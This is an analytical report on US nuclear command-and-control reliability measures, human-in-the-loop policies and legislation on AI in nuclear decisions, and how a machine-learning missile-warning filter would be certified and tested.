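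STRATCOM grades airborne links by how often the E-6B's radio tests reached a missile wing's silos over the previous 12 months. It considers 99 percent satisfactory and anything below 96 percent unacceptable, with intermediate grades in between. A separate grade covers two-way voice contact.

A yearly average can conceal very different problems. Suppose a wing holds 24 radio tests in a year. If the aircraft reaches every silo in 23 tests and none in the other, the result is

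23 ÷ 24 ≈ 95.8%

The wing would get the same unacceptable grade if one silo in 24 failed to respond in each test. But that pattern suggests faulty equipment at particular silos, whereas every silo failing at once suggests a single fault, perhaps in the aircraft. Commanders would need the individual results to tell which problem they had.

One percentage measures the condition of the missiles and the other measures a backup radio link, both in peacetime, so neither is the chance that a President's order would work.

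### How test results enter the war plan

Test results also help STRATCOM's planners estimate what a strike would do. Their main measure is damage expectancy, the probability of achieving the desired level of damage to a target. Hayes reproduces the formula from Instruction 526-01:

Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The first part is itself a product of four numbers:

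Probability of arrival = prelaunch survival × weapon reliability × probability of penetrating defenses × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

Prelaunch survival is the chance that an enemy does not destroy the weapon before launch. Weapon reliability is the chance that the warhead detonates at its intended location, leaving aside enemy action. The next factor is the chance that the weapon gets past enemy defenses. STRATCOM does not define "clipping terrain", but Hayes takes it to mean that the ground blocks the weapon's path, which would matter most for low-flying cruise missiles.

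The probability of damage depends on the weapon's explosive power, accuracy and height of detonation, and on the target's size and hardness. STRATCOM measures accuracy as the radius of a circle in which half of the weapons should land.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a weapon has a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch, a reliability of 0.90, a 0.95 chance of getting past defenses and a 0.99 chance of avoiding the terrain. Its probability of arrival is

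0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

If the probability of damage on arrival is 0.90, the damage expectancy is about 0.72.

This calculation assumes that the crew have received the order and acted on it. STRATCOM measures that separately as Command and Control Procedures (CCP) reliability, the probability that crews receive a valid EAM and complete every action needed to carry it out. The clock runs from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, and the crew have to finish within a time limit. If CCP reliability were 0.95 in the example, the chance that an attempt to order the strike would produce the desired damage would be

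0.72 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

STRATCOM requires the services to report CCP reliability so that it can find weaknesses and trends, but leaves it out of damage expectancy.

Each service also chooses its own way of calculating the number, subject to STRATCOM's approval, and some methods can make a serious decline look small. Suppose crews succeeded in 98 percent of tests every year for 20 years, and the rate then fell to 90 percent. With the same number of tests each year, the average over all 21 years would be 97.6 percent, while the average over the latest three would be 95.3 percent. STRATCOM requires an explanation of the method and a record of test failures and any results left out of the calculation, so its staff should be able to notice when this happens.

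### Does leaving out the order create false confidence?

Hayes argues that these methods may overstate how reliable nuclear command would be in wartime, and so make a President more willing to use nuclear weapons. He is right that damage expectancy leaves out the reliability of command, so a commander would be wrong to read a damage expectancy of 0.72 as the chance that ordering a strike will destroy the target.

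His claim about the President has less support, because he gives no evidence that a President or commander has misread the figure in this way. The difference between 0.72 and 0.69 is also unlikely to determine whether anyone starts a nuclear war. Omitting CCP reliability would matter much more if an attack had badly damaged communications. If that reliability fell to 0.50, the result in the example would be 0.36.

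Keeping the measures apart also helps a planner who thinks one weapon is too unreliable decide whether to assign a second to the same target. A second weapon helps if the two fail independently, but much less if both crews are waiting for the same message and it never arrives. The table continues the invented example, using a CCP reliability of 0.95 where the calculation includes it.

| Weapons assigned to the target | CCP left out | Each crew's order can fail independently | One failure stops the order to every crew |
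|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 94% |

Multiplying each weapon's damage expectancy by 0.95 gives the third column, which might lead planners to conclude that extra weapons could make up for poor communications. In the last column, no number of weapons can raise the chance above 95 percent. The real system has several ways to send an order, so the actual chance is probably between the values in the two columns.

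Hayes also relies on a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, that weakens the case for combining the measures. Carter wrote that no single probability could meaningfully describe whether communications would work during a nuclear attack. Links would fail and recover as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere, and operators would improvise in ways that peacetime tests could not reproduce. If Carter was right, including a peacetime CCP figure in the formula would make the result look more complete without making it much more accurate.

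The formula's more basic gap is that it accounts for an enemy who destroys the weapon before launch or shoots it down on the way, but not for one who cuts the communications that carry the order. CCP reliability would not fill that gap if the services measured it only in peacetime. The most useful report would show damage expectancy and CCP reliability side by side, state that damage expectancy assumes the order has arrived, and give a range of results for damaged communications. Planners could then see how much the results depend on communications without treating a guess about wartime as a test result.

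### What would measure negative control?

All these measures concern positive control. Negative control, which means preventing use without a valid order, needs different tests. CCP reliability covers only valid messages, so a crew that accepted every message without checking it could score perfectly.

One direct test would be to send crews a mix of valid and invalid exercise messages and count how many of each they accepted. The services may already do this in training, but the CCP definition does not include it. The two counts would need to be reported together, because a crew could reject every invalid message by rejecting everything.

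Even a perfect result would prove less than it seems. If crews rejected 1,000 invalid messages in a row, the usual statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the true rate of acceptance is below about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

That would be far too high a rate for nuclear weapons if the crew's check were the only barrier. But someone would also have to defeat the coded locks and get other crews to cooperate. Engineers therefore have to assess the barriers together and look for a single failure that could defeat several of them. Multiplying their separate failure rates would be misleading if one stolen set of codes could get past two barriers.

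The Department of Defense has long examined weapon safety through design standards, certification, safety studies and reviews, according to an older manual. These methods suit events that are too rare to measure by counting, but they depend on reviewers imagining the right failures. Records of lesser problems could add to them, including violations of the two-person rule, mistakes in handling codes, and the time that silos spend with their status unknown. A rise in any of these could give warning before anything worse happened.

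But a low count can also mean that people are not reporting their mistakes. If commanders punish crews for every violation they admit, the count may fall even as their behavior gets worse. Unannounced inspections would give an independent check.

### AI in monitoring and maintenance

Officials often present network monitoring and maintenance as safer uses of AI than advising the President. There is little published evidence that the military uses AI for either. Public accounts give no test results for the cyber defense work that Scharre and Depp mentioned, and Colonel Rose only suggested using AI to predict maintenance problems. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Cotton's 2025 statement to the Senate that STRATCOM still required data scientists with expertise in AI.

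Machine learning predictions are easier to check in maintenance than in missile warning. If a model predicts that a pump or circuit card will fail, technicians can inspect the part and find out whether the model was right. That feedback would be useful for a fleet with 410 known risks from aging parts, although a model would have few examples of the rarest failures.

Mistakes could still lead to unnecessary maintenance. If a model checked 50 missiles a day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would raise one false alarm every two days on average. If each alarm led to a visit, technicians would spend time on healthy equipment, and some of the work could take a missile off alert. Every visit also brings people close to a nuclear weapon, so more maintenance does not always improve safety.

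Network monitoring is harder to judge because it can include both detecting a problem and responding to it. STRATCOM's leaders have advocated AI for "system and network sensing, monitoring, and response capabilities", as quoted by Hayes. A program that senses a problem can alert an operator, who decides what to do and is therefore in the loop for the response. A program that responds might disconnect a suspicious computer or reroute messages before anyone has looked, which leaves the operator at best on the loop.

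Automatic disconnection could stop an intruder faster than a person could, but it could also cut off a working link in a crisis, when a sudden burst of urgent messages would look unusual. The network has never carried a real order to launch nuclear missiles, so a model trained on its traffic could learn only from exercise messages. Before letting a program disconnect links, STRATCOM would need to know how often it blocks legitimate messages, how quickly an operator could restore a link, and whether another route would stay open in the meantime.

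The measures in Instruction 526-01 do not answer those questions. Hayes proposes adding false alarm and missed detection rates, tests with deliberately misleading data, and measurements of how long people take to respond to an AI system's output. He acknowledges that STRATCOM may have updated the instruction since 2020. Hays points out that digital replacements for the old analog equipment also bring new risks, including electronic interference. Decades of good results from the old equipment are therefore only limited evidence about the new.

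Even simple monitoring can cause the failure it is supposed to detect, as routine status queries did in Wyoming in 2010. A new monitoring tool that sends its own queries would need the same kind of testing as the links it monitors, including a test of what happens when it sends too many queries.

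## The rules that require a human decision

Policy and law determine whether a person has to act. Since 2022, US officials and lawmakers have described the human role in nuclear decisions several times, in different words. Some versions cover only the choice to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings and advice that reach the President.

### Four wordings

The Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start and end the use of nuclear weapons.

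In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual defense policy law, Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). It named three things to protect: how weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

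In February 2026 a senior defense official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons." The official said no policy to let AI make that decision was under consideration (*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

In a May report to a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association, which quotes the report.

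| Text | Choosing to use nuclear weapons | Informing the choice | Carrying it out | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Assumes the President decides | Covered, for "critical" actions | Covered, for "critical" actions | Covered |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Assumes the President decides | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
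| US treaty report, May 2026 | Assumes the President decides | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The February statement is the narrowest but does not prove the Pentagon had narrowed its policy. The official was answering a newspaper's question about whether AI might make the decision, and the government used the broader wording three months later.

The published sentence containing the 2022 promise does not settle which actions count as "critical". In the warning network of 2011, software deleted duplicate reports without anyone's approval. If that deletion was critical to informing the President, similar software today would break the promise. If it was not, an official could argue that a machine learning filter that discards faint signals is not critical either, even though it could discard signals from a real missile.

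The May 2026 wording drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". This could make the rule looser, though it sounds stricter. If software discards background signals, identifies the missile and drafts the warning, and an officer then presses a button to release it, the 2026 promise is arguably kept, because a person was in the loop for informing the President. The 2022 wording requires a person for each critical action, so one officer at the end might not be enough. The change may only be tidier drafting, but a lawyer could use it to argue for the looser reading.

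Ending nuclear use gets less attention than starting it. To stop, a President would have to cancel later strikes and get that message to crews who had not yet fired. Keeping a human in the loop here means that software should neither call off a strike by itself nor continue one after the President has called it off.

The February statement came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company. A defense official said that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use the company's Claude model to help shoot down an ICBM heading for the United States. The official and Anthropic disagree about how the company replied, and the company says it has agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. None of the four texts prohibits this, because firing a conventional interceptor is not using a nuclear weapon. But if the same software also supplied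 the President's warning, the 2022 and May 2026 promises would apply to that use.

### Is the 2022 review still policy?

The Trump administration has not issued a Nuclear Posture Review since returning to office in 2025. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). He called the first Trump term's declaratory policy (its public position on when the country might use nuclear weapons) "very good".

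That position dates from the 2018 review and leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The 2022 review aimed to move toward declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, so at least that part of it no longer describes US policy. But in May the administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop. The May report is therefore a better source for current policy than the better-known 2022 review.

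Colby also told House members in March that his office was thinking about a nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that by August officials were previewing a policy shift based on a Nuclear Strategy Review. At STRATCOM's conference in Omaha, Colby argued for limited nuclear options proportionate to US stakes in regional crises. A limited strike makes sense only if the fighting can stop afterward, so this shift would make the promise about ending nuclear use more important.

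### Whom each text binds

| Text | Whom it binds | Who could change it | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review | The Defense Department, as policy | The President or the Secretary of Defense | None in law; superiors could object |
| Section 1638 | The executive branch, as a statement of national policy | Congress, by passing another law | No penalty and no loss of funds |
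| February 2026 statement | Nobody; it describes existing policy | The Pentagon | Embarrassment |
| May 2026 treaty report | The US government, politically | The President | Criticism from other governments |

Section 1638 is the only one of the four that a President cannot withdraw alone, but its wording is weak. Congress titled it a "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion, and its policy statement uses "should not" where a prohibition would use "shall not". It sets no penalty, requires no report and assigns nobody to check compliance. It also encourages some uses of AI, including better security for early warning networks and more efficient planning.

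Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section ensures final authorization stays under human control. "Ensures" is too strong, because the section has no means of enforcement. Encode's more defensible point is that Congress has now put the principle into a statute, so an official who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why it did not conflict with national policy.

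The difference between policy and law became more important in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear weapons. But when a vendor gives up its own limits, only the government's rules remain, and section 1638 does not clearly make any use of AI unlawful.

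Congress may also oversee the executive branch's political commitments, which have no legal force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. Members can request briefings, and a committee could ask STRATCOM which actions it counts as critical to informing the President, in a closed session if necessary. The answer might clarify the 2022 commitment more than another public statement would.

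### What a ban would and would not stop

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a firmer rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Five Republicans and 20 Democrats cosponsored it, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*.

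The bill would have written only part of the 2022 review into law, though ExecutiveGov (2023) described it as codifying the review. Its funding ban covered launching but not informing the President, which the review also covers. An AI system that produced a false warning would have been legal as long as a person ordered the launch.

The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. A proposal with the same aim appeared in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, along with several competing ones.

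| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (2023) | Spending on an autonomous launch without "meaningful human control" | Expired in January 2025 |
| S. 4113 | Pentagon use of AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation | Introduced in the Senate |
| Gillibrand bill (June 2026) | Use of AI to target nuclear weapons, among other limits | Introduced; the Senate committee left the targeting ban out of its defense bill |
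| Senate committee's defense bill (June 2026) | Use of AI or autonomy for any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation | Approved in committee on June 10, 2026 |

S. 4113, as summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, is about executing a launch, while the committee's text, as quoted by Liang, covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." A system that decided to launch and then told human crews to turn their keys would break the committee's rule, but might comply with a ban on execution alone. A system that used AI to carry out a President's order might comply with the committee's rule but break a ban on execution.

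The committee's rule would prohibit the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. It would still allow their manual mode and every other system that advises a person. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting would cover more of the planning process and be harder to apply. STRATCOM's planning software already helps match weapons with targets. Someone would have to decide which of its functions count as AI, and whether a planner who uses an AI summary of an enemy base has used AI for targeting.

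Press accounts describe the committee's nuclear ban differently. Liang calls it categorical. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) mentions nuclear launch and lethal force in one sentence that ends "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the condition could seem to apply to both. If it did, the nuclear ban would be much weaker. Liang's reading is better supported because he quotes the nuclear clause separately.

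*Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, credits her proposal with ensuring "that a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons", though she voted against the whole bill in committee. Liang traces most of the committee's AI language to a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

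The House committee told the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous systems and gave it more freedom over the content than the Senate committee did. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had only left committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the defense bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate committee's ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the President signs.

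The act for fiscal 2026 dealt with military AI more generally. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act's notable provisions include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

### The autonomous weapons directive and the nuclear rules

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive is often cited as the rule that keeps a human in the loop, but its standard is looser and can allow a weapon to choose its own targets after a person has switched it on.

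The Senate committee tried to make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. These would be improvements for a conventional drone. But this kind of supervision, known as having a human on the loop, is too weak a rule for a missile that nobody can stop after launch.

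The directive also applies only to weapons, and most of the automation in nuclear command is not a weapon. A program that filters satellite data or ranks options for the President does not select targets or fire at them. It could therefore fall outside the directive and still influence a nuclear decision more than any autonomous drone.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum replaced one signed by Biden and, in the view of Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), put speed of adoption ahead of caution.

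That phrase protects the President's authority, but it does not require a person to approve each action. A system can operate within the chain of command by doing exactly what a commander told it to do last week. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) raises a more basic problem, that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the directive were rewritten but the term stayed vague, people could still argue about which systems the directive covers.

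The Pentagon's nuclear rules are more concrete, and they do more to keep people involved in a launch. They include the two-person rule, the codes that crews must receive from outside, and the ban on storing a weapon's human-intent signal inside the weapon. They apply equally to a fixed-rule program and a language model, so they do not depend on how AI is defined. The Pentagon can rewrite its manuals, but it would also have to change equipment and retrain crews before a machine could launch anything, and many people would notice those changes.

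The Air Force also punishes people who break its launch center rules, as it did with the missile officers in 2013. The promise about informing the President carries no comparable penalty. If a headquarters let software discard warnings without review, it might be breaking the 2022 policy, but nobody there would have disobeyed a specific order. Enforcement is much weaker for warning and advice, where software has more influence, than for launch crews.

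### Johnson's lawsuits

In the 1980s, Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist in California, tried to get the courts to require a human decision. He argued that launch on warning had in practice handed the President's decision to computers, because a President with only minutes to act could do little more than accept the warning system's report. He also argued that the Constitution does not give a machine the power to start a war.

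The courts dismissed *Johnson v. Weinberger*, a suit against President Reagan's defense secretary, without ruling on whether Johnson was right about the computers. They treated the case as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988.

Johnson's argument was stronger for some attacks than for others. By Marsh's estimates, a President would have had time to ask questions about an ICBM attack, but hardly any if the missile came from a nearby submarine. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also weaken Johnson's argument, because officers rightly doubted their computers. The President could always decline to launch. Johnson's phrase "handed over" was therefore an exaggeration, but he was right that a person can have the legal power to decide and almost no opportunity to use it.

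A statutory ban might help a future plaintiff a little, because a judge would have a specific rule to apply. The plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury, probably without access to the classified facts. Congress and the Pentagon, rather than the courts, will probably have to enforce these rules.

### The statement with China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement was not legally binding, and it was narrower than Biden's own 2022 policy because it covered only the decision, not warning, advice or execution.

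Two years later, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether either government had taken steps in line with the statement. Cooperation on related matters was limited. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, and the five main nuclear powers had not agreed to American proposals that they notify one another of launches.

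In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On November 19 they met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its standard is weaker because a person can be "involved" without being in control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side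 has explained how the agreement will work.

### Is "human in the loop" enough?

Almost everyone in this debate wants to keep a human in the loop, but they disagree about whether that phrase is a sufficient standard.

Its defenders value it because governments that agree on little else can affirm it. All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty have endorsed some form of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In 2021, a commission on AI chartered by Congress proposed an even simpler version: "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". A government can accept that sentence without revealing how its warning system works. Encode also values such a rule because it still allows AI in early warning and communications, where it might prevent mistakes.

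A more demanding standard could lose some of these supporters. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law, while Pakistan supports using it. The objection may be convenient for Russia, but it has some basis, since two governments could sign an agreement containing the term and interpret it differently.

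Critics reply that the simple phrase has the same weakness. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient" because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the Post that having a person in the loop is not the whole issue, and asked "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?"

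The phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify what the person must know. It covers an officer who sees only a program's conclusion as well as one who can compare that conclusion with the original sensor reports, as Strategic Air Command's staff could in June 1980. A rule could require access to the original data without revealing secrets about the sensors.

Time to decide is harder to guarantee. If software sends an officer 40 alerts in ten minutes and each needs approval, the officer has 15 seconds for each one. An officer who approved them all without reading would still satisfy the usual definition of a human in the loop. The Pentagon could fix this by limiting the number of alerts or adding staff. It cannot lengthen a missile's flight, but nuclear powers could move away from plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball wants. That would do more to give the President time to decide than any restriction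 on AI, but many officials see prompt launch as part of deterrence and would reject the change.

The power to refuse cannot be the same for everyone. The President must be free to reject any option, and a warning officer must be free to call a report false. But positive control depends on launch crews carrying out valid orders, so a standard that required a "meaningful" chance to refuse at every step would conflict with it.

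Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Blocking actions started by software would reinforce the rule that a person must choose. But if a firebreak could also block an order from the President, a machine could override a human decision, contrary to the promises of 2022 and May 2026.

He would also require military officials to report regularly on their AI tools for nuclear operations. Governments could agree on reports more easily than on a shared definition because each could describe its own practice, but they could not easily check one another's reports. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

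The defenders of the simple rule have the better case on automatic launch, because a short rule is enough to forbid it and adding conditions could give governments more to argue about. The critics are right about warning and advice, where a person is nearly always present already and the quality of the decision depends on what that person can see and check. US promises since 2022 have mostly used one phrase to cover both launching and the systems that inform the President. It would be reasonable to keep the simple rule for launching and write separate, more technical rules for those systems.

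## Approving new software and checking it from outside

The Pentagon's published technical rules for nuclear software deal mainly with weapons and launch equipment and cover warning software much less thoroughly. Before the Air Force can use a new program to launch a missile, an organization other than the one that wrote it may have to check it, and a safety office must approve it.

### What the surety standards cover

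The rules start from four surety standards. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the military must have measures to:

1. keep a weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear explosion;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a proper order;
3. prevent anyone from arming, launching or releasing a weapon by mistake;
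4. prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

In this instruction, "prevent" means making an event as unlikely as possible, not ruling it out.

The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security". It now clearly covers an intruder who alters a weapon's software without going near the weapon. In the Department of Defense's announcement of the update, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024), an official said the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960."

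The new wording may not be fully in force, because the services follow their existing rules until they and the Pentagon publish new manuals to implement it. In January 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) still cited the Pentagon's 2014 manual.

None of the four standards covers false warnings. If a President believed one and ordered a strike, the order would still count as proper. The instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the equipment and people that support them. That definition does not obviously include an infrared satellite or the program that processes its data. For nuclear command and control, the instruction refers to a separate, classified directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets strict rules for warning software.

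### How a change gets approved

Nuclear certification is a military service's formal finding that something can safely do its nuclear job. People, procedures, equipment and software need it before they take part in nuclear operations, and the services keep evaluating them afterward.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) divides the work on software among several organizations. A program manager has overall responsibility and appoints the developers. If the Air Force Safety Center requires it, the manager also appoints a separate organization to verify their work, and the center must agree that this organization is independent. In the most demanding reviews, the checkers are independent of the developers in their technical work, management and funding. They look for anything unintended the program could do, as well as any failure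 to do what it should.

These criteria apply to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. A filter for missile warnings handles data about other countries' missiles, so it would probably fall outside the main criteria. If it exchanged data with a program they cover, the manual's rules on regression testing could apply. Regression testing means repeating old tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

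The manual defines software to include data files, configuration files and external parameters. A learned model's behavior depends on numbers set during training. Those numbers would presumably count as software, so retraining the model would create a new version that needed approval, even if the code had not changed. In a companion manual, the Department of the Air Force also requires the Safety Center's approval for changes that could affect the software of some ordinary equipment used around nuclear weapons.

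The Air Force has been revising the software manual. A 2022 change set out when developers may use continuous delivery, the practice of releasing small, frequent updates. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts later spent three days on a full rewrite. That work took place in June 2025, and publication was expected later that year, according to the Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. Any new rules on frequent updates would matter a great deal for machine learning, because engineers like to retrain a model whenever they have new data.

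### Who can refuse a change to the warning system

A system's configuration is the exact set of equipment, software versions and settings in use. A configuration control board is a committee that approves or rejects proposed changes and records those made, so that staff can reverse them.

Boards are especially important for missile warning because the Space Force, NORAD and STRATCOM share the system, and a change that looks minor to one can alter what another receives. Before the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD sent line checks to command posts. If a board had included members from those posts, they might have asked what would happen if a zero in a line check changed.

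STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center is supposed to look after the whole network, but Hays argues that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organizations. The center can point out that a new filter would cause trouble elsewhere. It matters more for safety whether the center could stop the Space Force from installing the filter.

### Putting a learned filter through the process

A company might offer to filter satellite warning data with a machine learning model trained on recordings of past launches and false detections. The model would score each hot spot and discard those with low scores before the crew sees them. It would replace a fixed-rule program, which discards hot spots that meet conditions a programmer wrote down.

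| Stage | Evidence for the fixed-rule filter | What is hard to show for the learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the requirement | The exact conditions for discarding a hot spot | What a low score means in physical terms |
| Independent verification | Checkers trace each rule to a requirement | That the model has no unintended behavior |
| Tests on past launches | Results, with a traceable cause for each error | Why it made an error, and when it would do so again |
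| Tests of an attack | Engineers can work out how each rule treats new data | Its behavior on attacks unlike its training data |
| Comparison with radar | A list of the data that each rule uses | That its errors are independent of the radar's |
| Configuration board | A list of changed lines and affected functions | That retraining changed only what engineers intended |
| Trials with crews | How crews cope when a known rule fails | How crews cope with errors that nobody predicted |

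Conventional software does not always match the description in the middle column. Large programs are hard to read, and after the false alarm of November 1979 nobody could reproduce exactly how simulated data had reached NORAD's live screens. But engineers at least know what kind of explanation to look for.

The cheapest serious test would be to run the new filter beside the old one for a year without letting it discard anything. Suppose that the new filter would really miss one launch in 10,000. The chance that it would get through a year's roughly 6,000 launches without a miss is

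0.9999^6,000 ≈ 55%

A perfect year would therefore be weak evidence that the true rate was lower than that. It would be even weaker evidence of how the filter would perform in an attack, when hundreds of missiles might rise together and nuclear explosions could change the background. Engineers could simulate attacks and leave one type, such as missiles launched from submarines, out of the training data. If the filter still recognized that type, they would have some evidence that it could handle unfamiliar attacks, though only types that someone had thought to simulate.

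Retraining the filter can introduce new errors even when it lowers the total. Suppose the first version makes 10 errors on 10,000 recorded events and a retrained version makes eight, only two of them on events the first version also got wrong. The retrained version then gets six events wrong that the first got right, and one of those six might be the kind of missile that worries NORAD most. The board would need to see each new error, not just the total, and crews would need to know that the filter now has different weaknesses.

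The model can lose its independence from the radar during training. Developers have to label which past hot spots were missiles, and the easiest way is to use the cases that radar confirmed. The model may then learn to ignore the launches that radar tends to miss. In service, the model and the radar would seem to confirm each other, although the model had been trained on the radar's results. The developers could reduce this risk by labeling the training data from other sources, and the checkers would need the training records to confirm that they had done so.

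Trials with crews come last, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation takes part in them. Under the 2024 surety instruction, the director observes tests of how well nuclear command and control systems would survive in realistic conditions and reports on them independently. The director's office also does its own cybersecurity assessments. But crews cannot catch errors in data they never see. If the filter dimmed doubtful hot spots instead of deleting them, crews could still check its work, and testers could measure how often they did. Given the evidence engineers could realistically gather, there is a much stronger case for a filter that highlights hot spots than for one that deletes them.

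### The fail-safe review

Certification covers one item at a time. A fail-safe review independently examines nuclear and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It can catch failures that two organizations miss when each certifies only its own part.

Congress ordered such a review in the defense policy law for fiscal 2022. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review described that review as covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the ITW/AA warning system. This was broader than the scope of the four surety standards because it clearly included warning.

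The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet*, written while the review was under way, called it the first formal review of US fail-safe procedures since the end of the Cold War. The group wanted Congress to oversee it and experts from outside the government to take part. These accounts make the review's purpose public, but they give no findings and don't establish whether the reviewers examined machine learning. An unclassified list of the systems and questions they covered would show whether they did, without exposing a weakness.

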